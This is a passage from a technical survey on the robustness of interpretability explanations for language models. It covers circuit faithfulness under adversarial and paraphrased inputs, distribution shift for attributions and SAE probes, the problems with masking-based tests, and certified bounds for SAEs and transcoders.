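|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The largest divergence for IOI with matched inputs is 15 times the mean. The worst results came from sentences that look harmless. In one, Stephen and Jacob "had a lot of fun at the house" and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. GPT-2 predicted "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob". The circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when romantic objects appear. But four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involved a basketball.

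The pairing of inputs mattered as much as the choice of circuit. Allowing any pairing raised the mean for IOI almost ninefold. The two researchers defend this harsher test by arguing that the proposed mechanism for IOI does not depend on the place or the object, so swapping them should not make the circuit perform worse. But seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" on those pairs. A worst-case score for a circuit therefore depends on two neighbourhoods, one for the text and one for the values that replace the ablated activations.

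A circuit's output can diverge widely from the model's and still give the same answer. In the ten worst unmatched pairs for greater-than, with divergences of up to 5.31, the circuit's top prediction always agreed with the model's, but in a matched IOI pair with a divergence of 5.60, the circuit chose the wrong name. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) explains that a small change can flip a close decision, while a larger one elsewhere may leave the answer unchanged. It finds that the published IOI circuit gives the same answer as the model on 99.00 percent of held-out inputs, which still allows severe failures like those above on the remaining one percent. The paper also finds that faithfulness scores can favour a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well than another of the same size.

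*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores a circuit by whether its answers match the model's, including the model's errors, because the circuit has to explain what the model does. If the model wrongly answers "John" when the correct answer is "Mary", a circuit that answers "Mary" would do well on an accuracy test but fail as an explanation.

Despite the word "adversarial" in their title, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled inputs at random instead of searching step by step for bad ones, so the true maxima may be higher. They prove how reliable sampling is for percentiles. With 1,282 independent samples, the sample's 96th percentile has a 95 percent probability of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. No such result is available for the maximum. If one input in a million makes the circuit fail, a million independent samples will miss it about 37 percent of the time.

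### Circuits on different kinds of input

Researchers can measure robustness to distribution shift by finding a circuit on one kind of input and testing it on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* does this for variants of the same task. If $C^i$ is the circuit found on variant $i$ and $D^j$ is test data from variant $j$, the score is the recovery ratio $f(C^i, D^j)$. This score measures how well the circuit works on its own variant when $i = j$ and how well it transfers to another variant otherwise.

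A study of transfer needs to report a circuit's scores on both its own variant and the other one, as this study does. On its own, the drop between the two scores can make a poor circuit look robust, since a circuit that scores 0.2 on both variants shows no drop. Of 59 circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast search method, 17 scored below 0.3 on their own variants, and four of those scored zero or less, no better than the fully ablated model.

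If the circuits estimated on two sets of inputs differ, the cause may be a change in the model's computation or an error in the estimates. Many studies estimate the effects of ablation from gradients, because testing each component directly takes a separate run of the model for every input. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes this method as a linear approximation and uses a refined version called EAP-IG. Two circuits can also share few connections and still both pass an ablation test if the model has several routes to the same answer.

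Comparing a circuit with random sets of connections gives some protection against overinterpreting it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This is a weak test, though, because a random set of connections will seldom form a working route from the input to the answer.

### Consistency across paraphrases

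Barez and colleagues include a formula for paraphrases in their wider evaluation framework. It leaves the components fixed and asks whether their effect on the model stays the same:

$$\text{Para-Consistency}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{x'}\big[s(S,x')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[s(S,x')^2\big]}\right]$$

S is a component or group of components, such as a circuit, and x' is a paraphrase of the original input x. The effect s(S, x') is how much the model's performance on x' falls when researchers ablate S. For each x, the formula divides the variance of these effects across its paraphrases by their mean square and subtracts the result from 1. It then averages over all the original inputs.

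Suppose that ablating a circuit lowers the logit difference by 3, 1 and 2 on three paraphrases of a sentence. The mean effect is 2, so the variance is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The mean square is (9 + 1 + 4)/3, or 4.67. The score is 1 − 0.67/4.67, or 0.86.

The score always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the recovery ratio can become very large when effects are small. It is undefined only if every effect is exactly zero. But it is an average, so it reveals little about the worst case. If the effect is 2 on ninety-nine paraphrases and 0 on the hundredth, the variance is 0.04, the mean square is 3.96 and the score is 0.99. The circuit played no part in the answer on the hundredth paraphrase, yet the score is only 0.01 below its maximum.

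The score also doesn't reflect the size of the effect. A component that lowers the logit difference by 0.001 on every paraphrase scores a perfect 1, although it is practically irrelevant. This is the same problem as with the constant explainer, so the score must be paired with a measure of how much the component matters.

The formula also doesn't distinguish warranted changes from unwarranted ones. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 for one wording and 3 for another, and ablating the circuit halves it both times. The circuit's share of the behaviour is the same, but its effects are 3 and 1.5, so the score is 0.90. Dividing each effect by the model's logit difference would correct this, but it would bring back the problem of a near-zero denominator.

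### Letting the adversary choose the ablation

In all of these tests, researchers decide in advance what to ablate, usually everything outside the circuit at once. This can hide components that matter. Suppose one component outside the circuit raises the logit difference by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Ablating both changes nothing, so the circuit passes. Ablating only one changes the logit difference by 5, which shows that the model's answer depended on the two effects canceling out.

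Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a method around this problem. Adversarial parameter decomposition splits a model's parameters, the fixed numbers it learned in training, into many simple subcomponents that add up to the original. For any one input, only a few of these should be necessary. The method requires that all the others can be removed in any combination, wholly or in part, without spoiling the output. In simplified form, the adversary looks for

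$$\max_{a}\; D\big(f(x),\,f_a(x)\big)$$

where f(x) is the model's normal output, D is a measure of divergence, and a lists how much of each unnecessary subcomponent to remove. This has the same shape as the general template, except that the input stays fixed and the neighbourhood consists of ablations.

An earlier version of the method chose the ablations at random, which is a much weaker test. For example, 10,000 unnecessary subcomponents might each shift the logit difference by 0.001, half of them up and half down, with effects that add. Removing a random half would typically change the logit difference by about 0.05, because most of the shifts cancel. An adversary who removed the 5,000 that push it up would change it by 5.

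Bushnaq and colleagues trained their decomposition on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They compared it with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's layers from that layer's input. When the evaluation procedure differed from the training procedure, their decomposition held up better than transcoders trained end to end. Miller and colleagues had found this kind of sensitivity to the evaluation procedure in circuits.

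It did not withstand an unlimited search. The output divergence was 0.83 after about 20 steps of the adversary's search and 40.2 after 320. As with attacks on attributions, the score means little unless the length of the search is reported with it.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that robustness can be too high as well as too low, so a good explanation need not survive the longest possible search for failures. If robustness is too low, explanations of single inputs do not combine into an explanation of the model. Suppose subcomponents P and Q are enough to explain one text, and P and R are enough for another. A combined account would say that P, Q and R explain both. But if R disturbs the output on the first text unless another, supposedly unnecessary subcomponent cancels its effect, the combined account fails on that text.

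A requirement that is too strict, however, rules out valid explanations. In the example with 10,000 subcomponents, each one has a negligible effect, so leaving them all out of the explanation seems reasonable. The adversary can still make the explanation fail by lining up thousands of these tiny effects, which would never line up in normal use. To pass, the explanation would have to list a large share of the subcomponents as necessary, which would make it too long to be useful.

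Bushnaq and colleagues propose that the level of robustness required should depend on the intended use. An engineer who wants to understand one answer could accept a decomposition that fails after a long search, while someone combining explanations of thousands of inputs would have reason to demand more robustness. The number of search steps could therefore properly differ between studies with different purposes.

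## What does "out of distribution" mean for an explanation?

An adversarial search starts from a text and alters it, so researchers can compare the explanations for the original and altered texts. Distribution shift usually provides no such pairs. If a classifier fitted to film reviews starts receiving restaurant reviews, no restaurant review is an altered version of a film review, so the template's distance between E(x) and E(x') can't be computed. Researchers therefore score the explanations on each dataset separately, usually for faithfulness, and compare the scores.

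"Out of distribution" has three meanings in this research:

- The text is unlike the data used to train the model.
- The text is unlike the data used to fit the tool that explains the model, such as an SAE, a probe or a simplified copy of the model.
- The test of the explanation creates an unfamiliar input, for example by blanking out words.

An input can be out of distribution in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose a model was trained on English and French text, but its sparse autoencoder (SAE) was trained only on activations from English text. A French film review is in distribution for the model but not for the SAE. A researcher might also test an attribution by blanking out half the words in an English review. The original review is in distribution for the model, but the blanked version may not be.

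### Text that is unfamiliar to the model

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) expected attributions to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, but the faithfulness scores often rose. They fine-tuned BERT separately on each of six sets of reviews, then tested each model on held-out reviews from the same set and on two other sets. They compared five attribution methods, with random scores as a control.

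One of their tests, comprehensiveness, masks the top-ranked words and measures how far the model's confidence falls:

$$\mathrm{NormComp}=\frac{\max\big(0,\,f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})\big)}{\max\big(0,\,f(x)-f(x_0)\big)}$$

Here f is the probability of the label that the model gave to the full text x, $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without the top-ranked words R, and $x_0$ is a blank input. The score for the other test, sufficiency, is 1 minus the same ratio, but with the text that keeps only the words in R in place of $x_{\setminus R}$. Both scores are averages over four sizes of R, from 2 to 50 percent of the tokens.

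Comprehensiveness was higher on unfamiliar text in 41 of 60 comparisons, but the random scores also rose in 10 of the 12 pairs of datasets. The table shows comprehensiveness for DeepLift, which scores words by comparing the model's activations with those for a blank input. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains full film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews.

| Model fitted to | Tested on | DeepLift | Random scores | Difference |
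|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| IMDB | SST | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

DeepLift's score rose every time, but its lead over random scores stayed the same or shrank. Only one method, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, beat random scores in every case. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the increases in raw scores misleading and recommend judging a method by how far it exceeds the random baseline, which could be measured by subtracting or dividing. For the model fitted to Yelp, DeepLift's lead is 0.04 on both Yelp and IMDB, but as a share of the random score it falls from 33 to 21 percent.

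The study did not test why the scores rise, but the formula may be one reason. Suppose masking the top words lowers the model's confidence by 0.09 on any text, and its confidence on a blank input is 0.50. On a familiar text with a confidence of 0.95, the score is 0.09/0.45, or 0.20. On an unfamiliar text with a confidence of 0.70, it is 0.09/0.20, or 0.45. The score more than doubles because the model started out less confident. The model may also be less stable on unfamiliar text, so that removing any words changes its confidence more. Either effect would raise the random scores too.

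Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested rationalization models, which label a text using only a selection of its words. One type, HardKuma, performed about as well on unfamiliar data as a comparable full-text model in 9 of 12 cases. But the selections depended heavily on the training data. A model trained on SST selected 56.8 percent of the words in SST sentences, while one trained on Yelp selected 14.1 percent. Both selections are faithful by design, so the difference reflects the models more than the quality of the explanations.

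Written reasons can fail on unfamiliar text even when the model's answer is right. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tests a model that labels how two sentences are related and writes a reason for the label. The author checked the reasons by hand for the first 100 pairs in each of two unfamiliar datasets. Among the correctly labelled pairs, 30.64 percent of the reasons were correct on SICK-E but only 1.92 percent on MultiNLI. The wrong reasons on SICK-E were generally true and on topic, while those on MultiNLI were mostly nonsense or off topic. This check measures whether a reason justifies the label, not whether it describes the model's computation, so the figures are not comparable with faithfulness scores.

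### Text that is unfamiliar to the explanation tool

Researchers often study a simplified copy of a model because the original is too complicated to follow. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such copies still match the original on new kinds of data. They trained small language models on sequences of brackets, such as "([])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep.

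The researchers made one kind of copy by recording the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to, using 1,000 training sequences. They kept only the few directions in which these vectors varied most. With as few as four directions, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the copy would have wrongly expected the original to fail on some of these new patterns.

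A second simplification, which required no fitting to data, made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but not on sequences with deeper nesting. There the original was about 75 percent accurate and the simplified model did slightly better, so it made the original look more capable than it was.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the copies built from a few directions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer detail that the model needed on new patterns. Fitting a copy to more varied data might help, but one that keeps only the strongest directions could still drop a weak feature that matters only in unusual cases.

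Friedman and colleagues also trained somewhat larger models to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified copies matched these models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference. The drop in agreement was larger when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one component, simplification reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the other languages. Both experiments used small models and simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues think that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger discrepancies.

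*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied distribution shift in a much larger model, Gemma 2 9B. It compared ordinary probes, which read the model's raw activations, with SAE probes, which read a small selection of SAE features to detect the same properties. It tested both on eight datasets whose texts had been changed, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The ordinary probes generally performed better on these datasets.

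One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a random text with the phrase scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tested the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature was most active in English and inactive in French.

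Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant features that happened to be useful in the original data. They had a language model rank the features by relevance for three of the datasets and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen under the shift. The main problem therefore seems to be that even relevant features do not carry over to new kinds of text.

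As with adversarial edits, when an ordinary probe still works on the shifted text, the activations contain information that the SAE features missed. Karne's results for Serbian, described earlier, fit this pattern.

### Measuring the loss

Researchers can summarise the effect of a shift in several ways:

- **The score gap** is the score on familiar data minus the score on new data, sometimes as a percentage of the first score.
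- **The worst-group score** is the lowest score on any of several groups of data, such as different languages.
- **Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate** applies to detectors such as probes. Researchers set an alarm threshold that, for example, 1 percent of harmless texts exceed, and measure the share of harmful texts that exceed it.

A small gap does not imply a good explanation on the new data. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) explained a neural network that predicted whether defendants released on bail would commit new crimes. The explanations were simple models fitted to imitate the network on defendants from one US state and tested on defendants from another. Fidelity is the share of defendants for whom the explanation and the network gave the same prediction.

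| Explanation | Fidelity in first state | Fidelity in second state | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 | 19% |
| Single robust linear model | 0.61 | 0.59 | 3% |

The linear model's score drops less between the two states, so it is more robust by this measure, but LIME matches the network more often in both. Someone who needs an explanation for the second state would do better with LIME.

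The average gap and the worst-group score can also favour different tools. Suppose two probes each have an AUC of 0.95 in English. Probe A scores 0.90 in French, 0.90 in German and 0.60 in Serbian, while probe B scores 0.75 in all three. Probe A has the smaller average gap from English (0.15 against 0.20), but probe B has the better worst-group score (0.75 against 0.60).

A probe's recall at a fixed threshold can fall on new inputs while its AUC stays the same. Suppose a probe gives harmless English requests scores spread evenly between 0 and 4, and harmful ones scores spread evenly between 6 and 10. A threshold of 3.96 flags 1 percent of the harmless requests and all of the harmful ones. Now suppose every score is 4 points lower in French. Harmful requests still always score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC is 1 in both languages and the AUC gap is zero. But the harmful requests now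 score between 2 and 6, so the same threshold flags only 51 percent of them.

Lowering the threshold by 4 points would restore full recall, but the operator would need to know which French requests are harmless to do that. If the operator cannot find out before using the probe, the recall at the old threshold is the relevant figure. If labelled French examples are available, the AUC better indicates what the probe can achieve.

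### An objective for shifted data, and why it does not fit text

Lakkaraju and colleagues also proposed a way to build explanations that resist distribution shift. They start with the distribution p of the original data, such as a table of patients' records, and add the same vector δ to every record. The result is the shifted distribution

$$p_\delta(x)=p(x-\delta)$$

If δ adds five years to age and leaves the other columns alone, a 50-year-old is as common in the shifted data as a 45-year-old with otherwise identical values was in the original. Let f be the model and g a simple model that serves as its explanation. The best robust explanation is the g with the smallest worst-case error:

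$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\delta}\big[\ell(g(x),f(x))\big]$$

Here ℓ measures the disagreement between g and f, and Δ is the set of permitted shifts. Lakkaraju and colleagues limit how much any one column can change and how much all columns can change in total.

Because the worst shift is hard to compute, they minimise an upper bound instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(g(x+\delta),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

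In this version each record can move in its own worst direction, so the bound can be much higher than the true worst case. Suppose g is wrong about half the patients if everyone is a year older, and about the other half if everyone is a year younger. Either shift causes errors for half of the patients, but the bound counts an error for all of them.

On tables of bail, school and health records, the fidelity of the method's explanations fell by at most about 7 percent when the data shifted, compared with 12 to 23 percent for LIME, SHAP and a third method, MUSE. The versions that combined several simple models also matched or nearly matched the fidelity of the best of these three methods on the original data.

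The definition does not carry over to text, because subtracting a vector from a sentence is undefined. Researchers could add δ to each token's embedding instead, but, as noted earlier, most points in embedding space match no real text. Adding δ also leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so it cannot represent a shift from single sentences to much longer full reviews. No single δ turns a collection of film reviews into a collection of restaurant reviews either, because the two differ in topics, vocabulary and structure.

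The definition is narrow even for tabular data. Adding the same δ to every record cannot change the correlation between two columns, yet Lakkaraju and colleagues open their paper with an example where such a correlation no longer holds. Their upper bound covers some of these changes because it allows records to shift separately.

For text, the maximum could be taken over a list of real datasets rather than over vectors. The objective would then be to minimise the worst-group error, which is the highest error on any dataset in the list. But the result would depend on which datasets the researchers included, and it would guarantee nothing about other datasets.

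### Unfamiliar inputs that the test creates

Comprehensiveness and many other faithfulness tests mask words and treat a fall in the model's confidence as a sign that those words mattered. But people rarely write texts full of gaps, so its confidence may fall because the input is strange.

In *Faithful to Whom?*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a positive film review and removed its words in order of importance, as ranked by an attribution. In one version they replaced each word with the model's placeholder for unknown words, and in the other they deleted it. The table shows the classifier's confidence that the phrase was positive.

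| Words removed so far | Placeholder | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The classifier was almost 95 percent confident that the single word "words" was positive. Removing five words would lower its confidence by less than 5 points, which would suggest that the attribution had missed the model's reasons. With the same attribution, removing only three words would lower confidence by 27 points if they were replaced with placeholders, or by 11 if they were deleted.

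Crothers and colleagues used a measure called fidelity, which masks words in order of importance until the label changes:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{C_k}{n_k}$$

K is the number of texts, $n_k$ is the number of tokens in text k, and $C_k$ is the number of those tokens masked when the label changes. A text whose label never changes contributes zero, however good the explanation is.

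Crothers and colleagues applied one attribution method to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, the two models classified almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.903 and 0.907, but fidelity was 0.304 for BERT and 0.118 for RoBERTa. Masking never changed RoBERTa's label for 86 percent of the comments in the sample, compared with 9 percent for BERT. An earlier study, in which RoBERTa scored lower on a similar test, had suggested that it might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how each model responds to masks.

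About 91 percent of the Wikipedia comments were not toxic, and deleting words from a polite comment is unlikely to make it toxic. A model that still labels the comment non-toxic is arguably behaving well, but this counts as a failure of the explanation under the fidelity measure. After BERT was trained on altered texts, its fidelity on unaltered comments from another dataset, Civil Comments, also rose from 0.103 to between 0.321 and 0.805, depending on which attack program had produced the training texts. The attribution method was the same, so it is unlikely to have become up to eight times as faithful.

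To check whether masked texts were unfamiliar to the models, the researchers measured how far the models' internal representations of these texts were from the average representation of unmasked texts. The distance grew with the number of masks. For short film-review phrases, masking just two words produced representations far from those of ordinary phrases. These results support the idea that masked texts lie outside the training data, but they do not prove that unfamiliarity caused the differences in fidelity.

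### What the unfamiliar input does to the score

A common objection to masking is that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because the model lost information or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this objection too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for a particular trained model, because replacing the words changed the prediction. Asking what would have happened if the masked text had been familiar means asking about a different model trained on different data.

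People expect a word's importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues object that masking scores can reflect other things. If the mask never appeared in training, the model's response to it depends largely on the model's random starting values and its designers' choices. They call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that mean something different from what people take them to mean.

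When a model is trained to classify single words, masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask, so every importance score depends on the model's response to that mask. Suppose two copies of the model differ only in their random starting values, and both give "tedious" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If one copy gives the mask 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the importance of "tedious" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second. These scores differ by a factor of nine, even though both copies learned the same thing about the word.

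The same argument applies to tests for evaluating explanations. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, point out that several of these tests, including infidelity, do not check whether the inputs they create are unfamiliar to the model. Setting activations to zero in a circuit test can cause a similar problem inside the model.

### Repairs and their costs

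Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The table lists five of them.

| Repair | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Compares the score with the score for randomly chosen words | The inputs are still unfamiliar |
| Likely replacements | Fills each gap with plausible words and averages the model's responses | Needs many extra runs and a way to predict the words |
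| Counterfactual training | Trains the model on masked texts as well as normal ones | Produces a different model |
| ROAR | Removes the top-ranked features from the training data and retrains | Can only evaluate many explanations at once |
| EVAL-X | Trains a separate model on masked texts to evaluate explanations | The separate model may behave differently from the original |

A random baseline is the easiest fix, but it works only if removing random words disturbs the model about as much as removing important ones. Replacing words with plausible alternatives produces more natural text, but it can hide a word's importance. If the most likely replacement for "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film" is "dull", the model's confidence will hardly fall, even if "tedious" was the reason for its answer.

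Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training. They add a copy of every text in a training batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens, so the model learns from data how to respond to masked texts. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to masking. Some ways of removing words also produced more familiar inputs than others, but this choice mattered much less than the training. Hase and colleagues do not guarantee that the training removes all influence of the random starting values.

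The larger drawback is that the method needs access to training. It can't explain a decision made by an existing model, because the retrained model may have reached the same answer in another way. A developer can avoid this problem by deploying the retrained model, but would have to plan for it. The extra examples also teach the model to predict a label from a few leftover words, which may change what it relies on in complete texts.

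### Why no single distance between datasets predicts the loss

A robustness formula can't generally use a single measure of how far new data lies from familiar data to predict how much an explanation will deteriorate. A simplified example, adapted from one by Lakkaraju and colleagues, shows why. Suppose the words "sometimes" and "tedious" appear together in half of a set of reviews, and neither appears in the other half. A model labels a review negative whenever it contains "sometimes". One explanation is that the model relies on "sometimes", and another is that it relies on "tedious". Both explanations correctly predict every label the model gives in this set.

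In a new set of reviews, each word still appears in half of the reviews, but independently of the other. The explanation based on "sometimes" is still always right, while the accuracy of the one based on "tedious" falls from 100% to 50%. The model and the two datasets are the same for both explanations, so the distance between the datasets can't explain why only one of them became less accurate.

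A distance can limit the loss without predicting it. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two datasets in how often any group of texts occurs, and an explanation's error rate can't rise by more than this distance. In the example the distance is 0.5, because reviews with exactly one of the two words make up none of the original set and half of the new one. The error rate of the explanation based on "tedious" rises by the full 0.5. But real collections of film and restaurant reviews share almost no identical texts, so the distance between them is close to 1, and the limit allows almost any loss.

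Experiments also show that the effect of a shift depends on what is being explained and how. Friedman and colleagues found that deeper nesting reduced the match between model and copy for brackets but not for Java code. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested different kinds of shift in artificial data. LIME and SHAP lost almost as much fidelity as MUSE, the least robust method, when the correlations between columns changed, but came closer to the most robust method when the averages changed.

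The direction of the shift also matters. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested a model trained on grocery reviews on reviews of musical instruments, and vice versa. For the attribution method based on attention and gradients, the lead over random scores in comprehensiveness rose from 0.22 to 0.28 when moving from groceries to instruments, but fell from 0.26 to 0.24 in the other direction. A distance metric gives the same value in both directions, so it could not have predicted both results.

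A better predictor would also have to account for the model and the explanation, especially whether the shift breaks a pattern that the explanation depends on. For a simplified copy of the model, we can check this directly by running both on the new texts and counting how often they agree, which does not require labels. Attributions have no equally direct check, because the usual tests mask words and so add more unfamiliar inputs.

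## Can a worst-case score be proved?

Most of the worst-case scores in the previous sections come from attacks, and a longer search might find something worse, as with the parameter decompositions of Bushnaq and colleagues. If an attack finds an altered text that keeps only 8 of the original's top 20 features, the true worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 8.

Ruling out a worse case requires a certified bound, which is a limit proved to hold for every input in a stated set.

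### How a proof differs from an attack

A verifier is a program that proves such bounds. It works out the range of values that each number in the network can take over the whole set of inputs, instead of trying inputs one at a time. Suppose a feature's score is 2a − b, where a and b are activations. If a always lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, the score must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. If the feature is active whenever its score is above 1, none of the infinitely many inputs in the set can switch it off.

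These ranges are often wider than they need to be. If a later step subtracts a from itself, the result is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only the range of a will allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Better verifiers track some of the connections between values, but the excess still tends to grow from layer to layer. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that a bad input exists.

Both kinds of bound depend on the effort put into them. A short attack makes an explanation look more robust than it is, while a loose proof makes it look less robust, so the true value lies between the two bounds.

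### Comparing a layer with its stand-in

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated both kinds of bound for SAEs and transcoders. They call these "interpretable replacement networks" because researchers study their features in place of the model's own computation.

To build their ideal set, they take the smallest convex region of embedding space that contains the embeddings of all of a word's synonyms, do this for each word, and combine the regions. This covers every combination of synonyms without listing them all, and a ten-word text with five options for each word has almost 10 million.

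Verifiers can't yet carry such a set through a whole language model without the ranges becoming too wide to be useful, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set at each layer in their experiments. They took 1,000 sentences and chose one target word in each, preferring words with many meanings. They paraphrased the words before the target, ran the paraphrases through the model and recorded the target's activations. The set is the smallest box around those activations. For GPT-2, the box has a lower and an upper limit for each of 768 numbers. Activations from a paraphrase they did not run may fall outside it.

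A stand-in is δ-equivalent to its layer on a set H if, for every activation h in H,

$$\|h-\mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta \quad\text{(for an SAE)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\mathrm{MLP}(h)-\mathrm{TC}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta \quad\text{(for a transcoder)}$$

SAE(h) is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, MLP(h) is the output of the part of the layer that the transcoder imitates, and TC(h) is the transcoder's output. The bars with the subscript ∞ mean the largest difference between any two corresponding numbers. If the layer outputs (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the transcoder outputs (1.9, 1.3, 0.5), the largest difference is 0.3. A smaller δ means that the SAE or transcoder is a more faithful stand-in.

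This definition handles warranted change better than a comparison of feature lists, because it compares the stand-in with the layer at the same altered point. If the stand-in's output changes with the layer's, δ stays small. The definition also detects the equivalent of the constant explainer, a stand-in whose active features never change. But as Ladner and Althoff point out, even a faithful stand-in may have no feature for something unsafe.

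An attack gives a lower bound on δ, and a proof gives an upper bound. For an SAE on layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 when the paraphrases changed one word, so the true median is known to within a factor of about four. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the median bounds were 0.187 and 1.935, a factor of about ten apart.

Part of that width comes from the SAE's design. It keeps only the 32 highest-scoring of its 131,072 features, so the verifier has to work out which features could be among those 32. The verifier could not decide this for 5,336 features under one-word changes, or for 131,037, nearly all of them, under full rephrasings. JumpReLU SAEs also have looser bounds, because a feature's value jumps at its threshold. A difference in certified bounds between two SAEs with different activation rules therefore partly reflects how easy each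 is to verify.

The gap on GPT-2 was larger in later layers. The lower bound from attacks rose along with the certified bound, so loose proofs cannot fully explain the larger gap.

### How many features survive a paraphrase?

Ladner and Althoff also used attacks to measure the Jaccard index between the top 20 features before and after an alteration. The table shows the result for the worst layer of each model. The first two columns of results use WordNet synonyms as replacements.

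| Model | Stand-in | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
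| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An index of 0.27 means that the two lists share 8 or 9 of their 20 features, and 0.05 means about 2. The reductions of 73 and 95 percent reported in the paper's text are for the GPT-2 SAE, the most fragile stand-in in the table. For the GPT-2 transcoder, the reductions were 30 and 62 percent. On both Gemma models, however, the SAE was more stable than the transcoder.

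The attacks searched the box around the paraphrases' activations, and most of that box matches no sentence. A box around the activations of just two sentences has up to 2^768 corners, and the sentences occupy only two of them. The attack may therefore have found a point that no paraphrase can produce, in which case real paraphrases do less damage than the table indicates. A certified bound doesn't have this problem, because a feature that survives everywhere in the box also survives for every real sentence in it.

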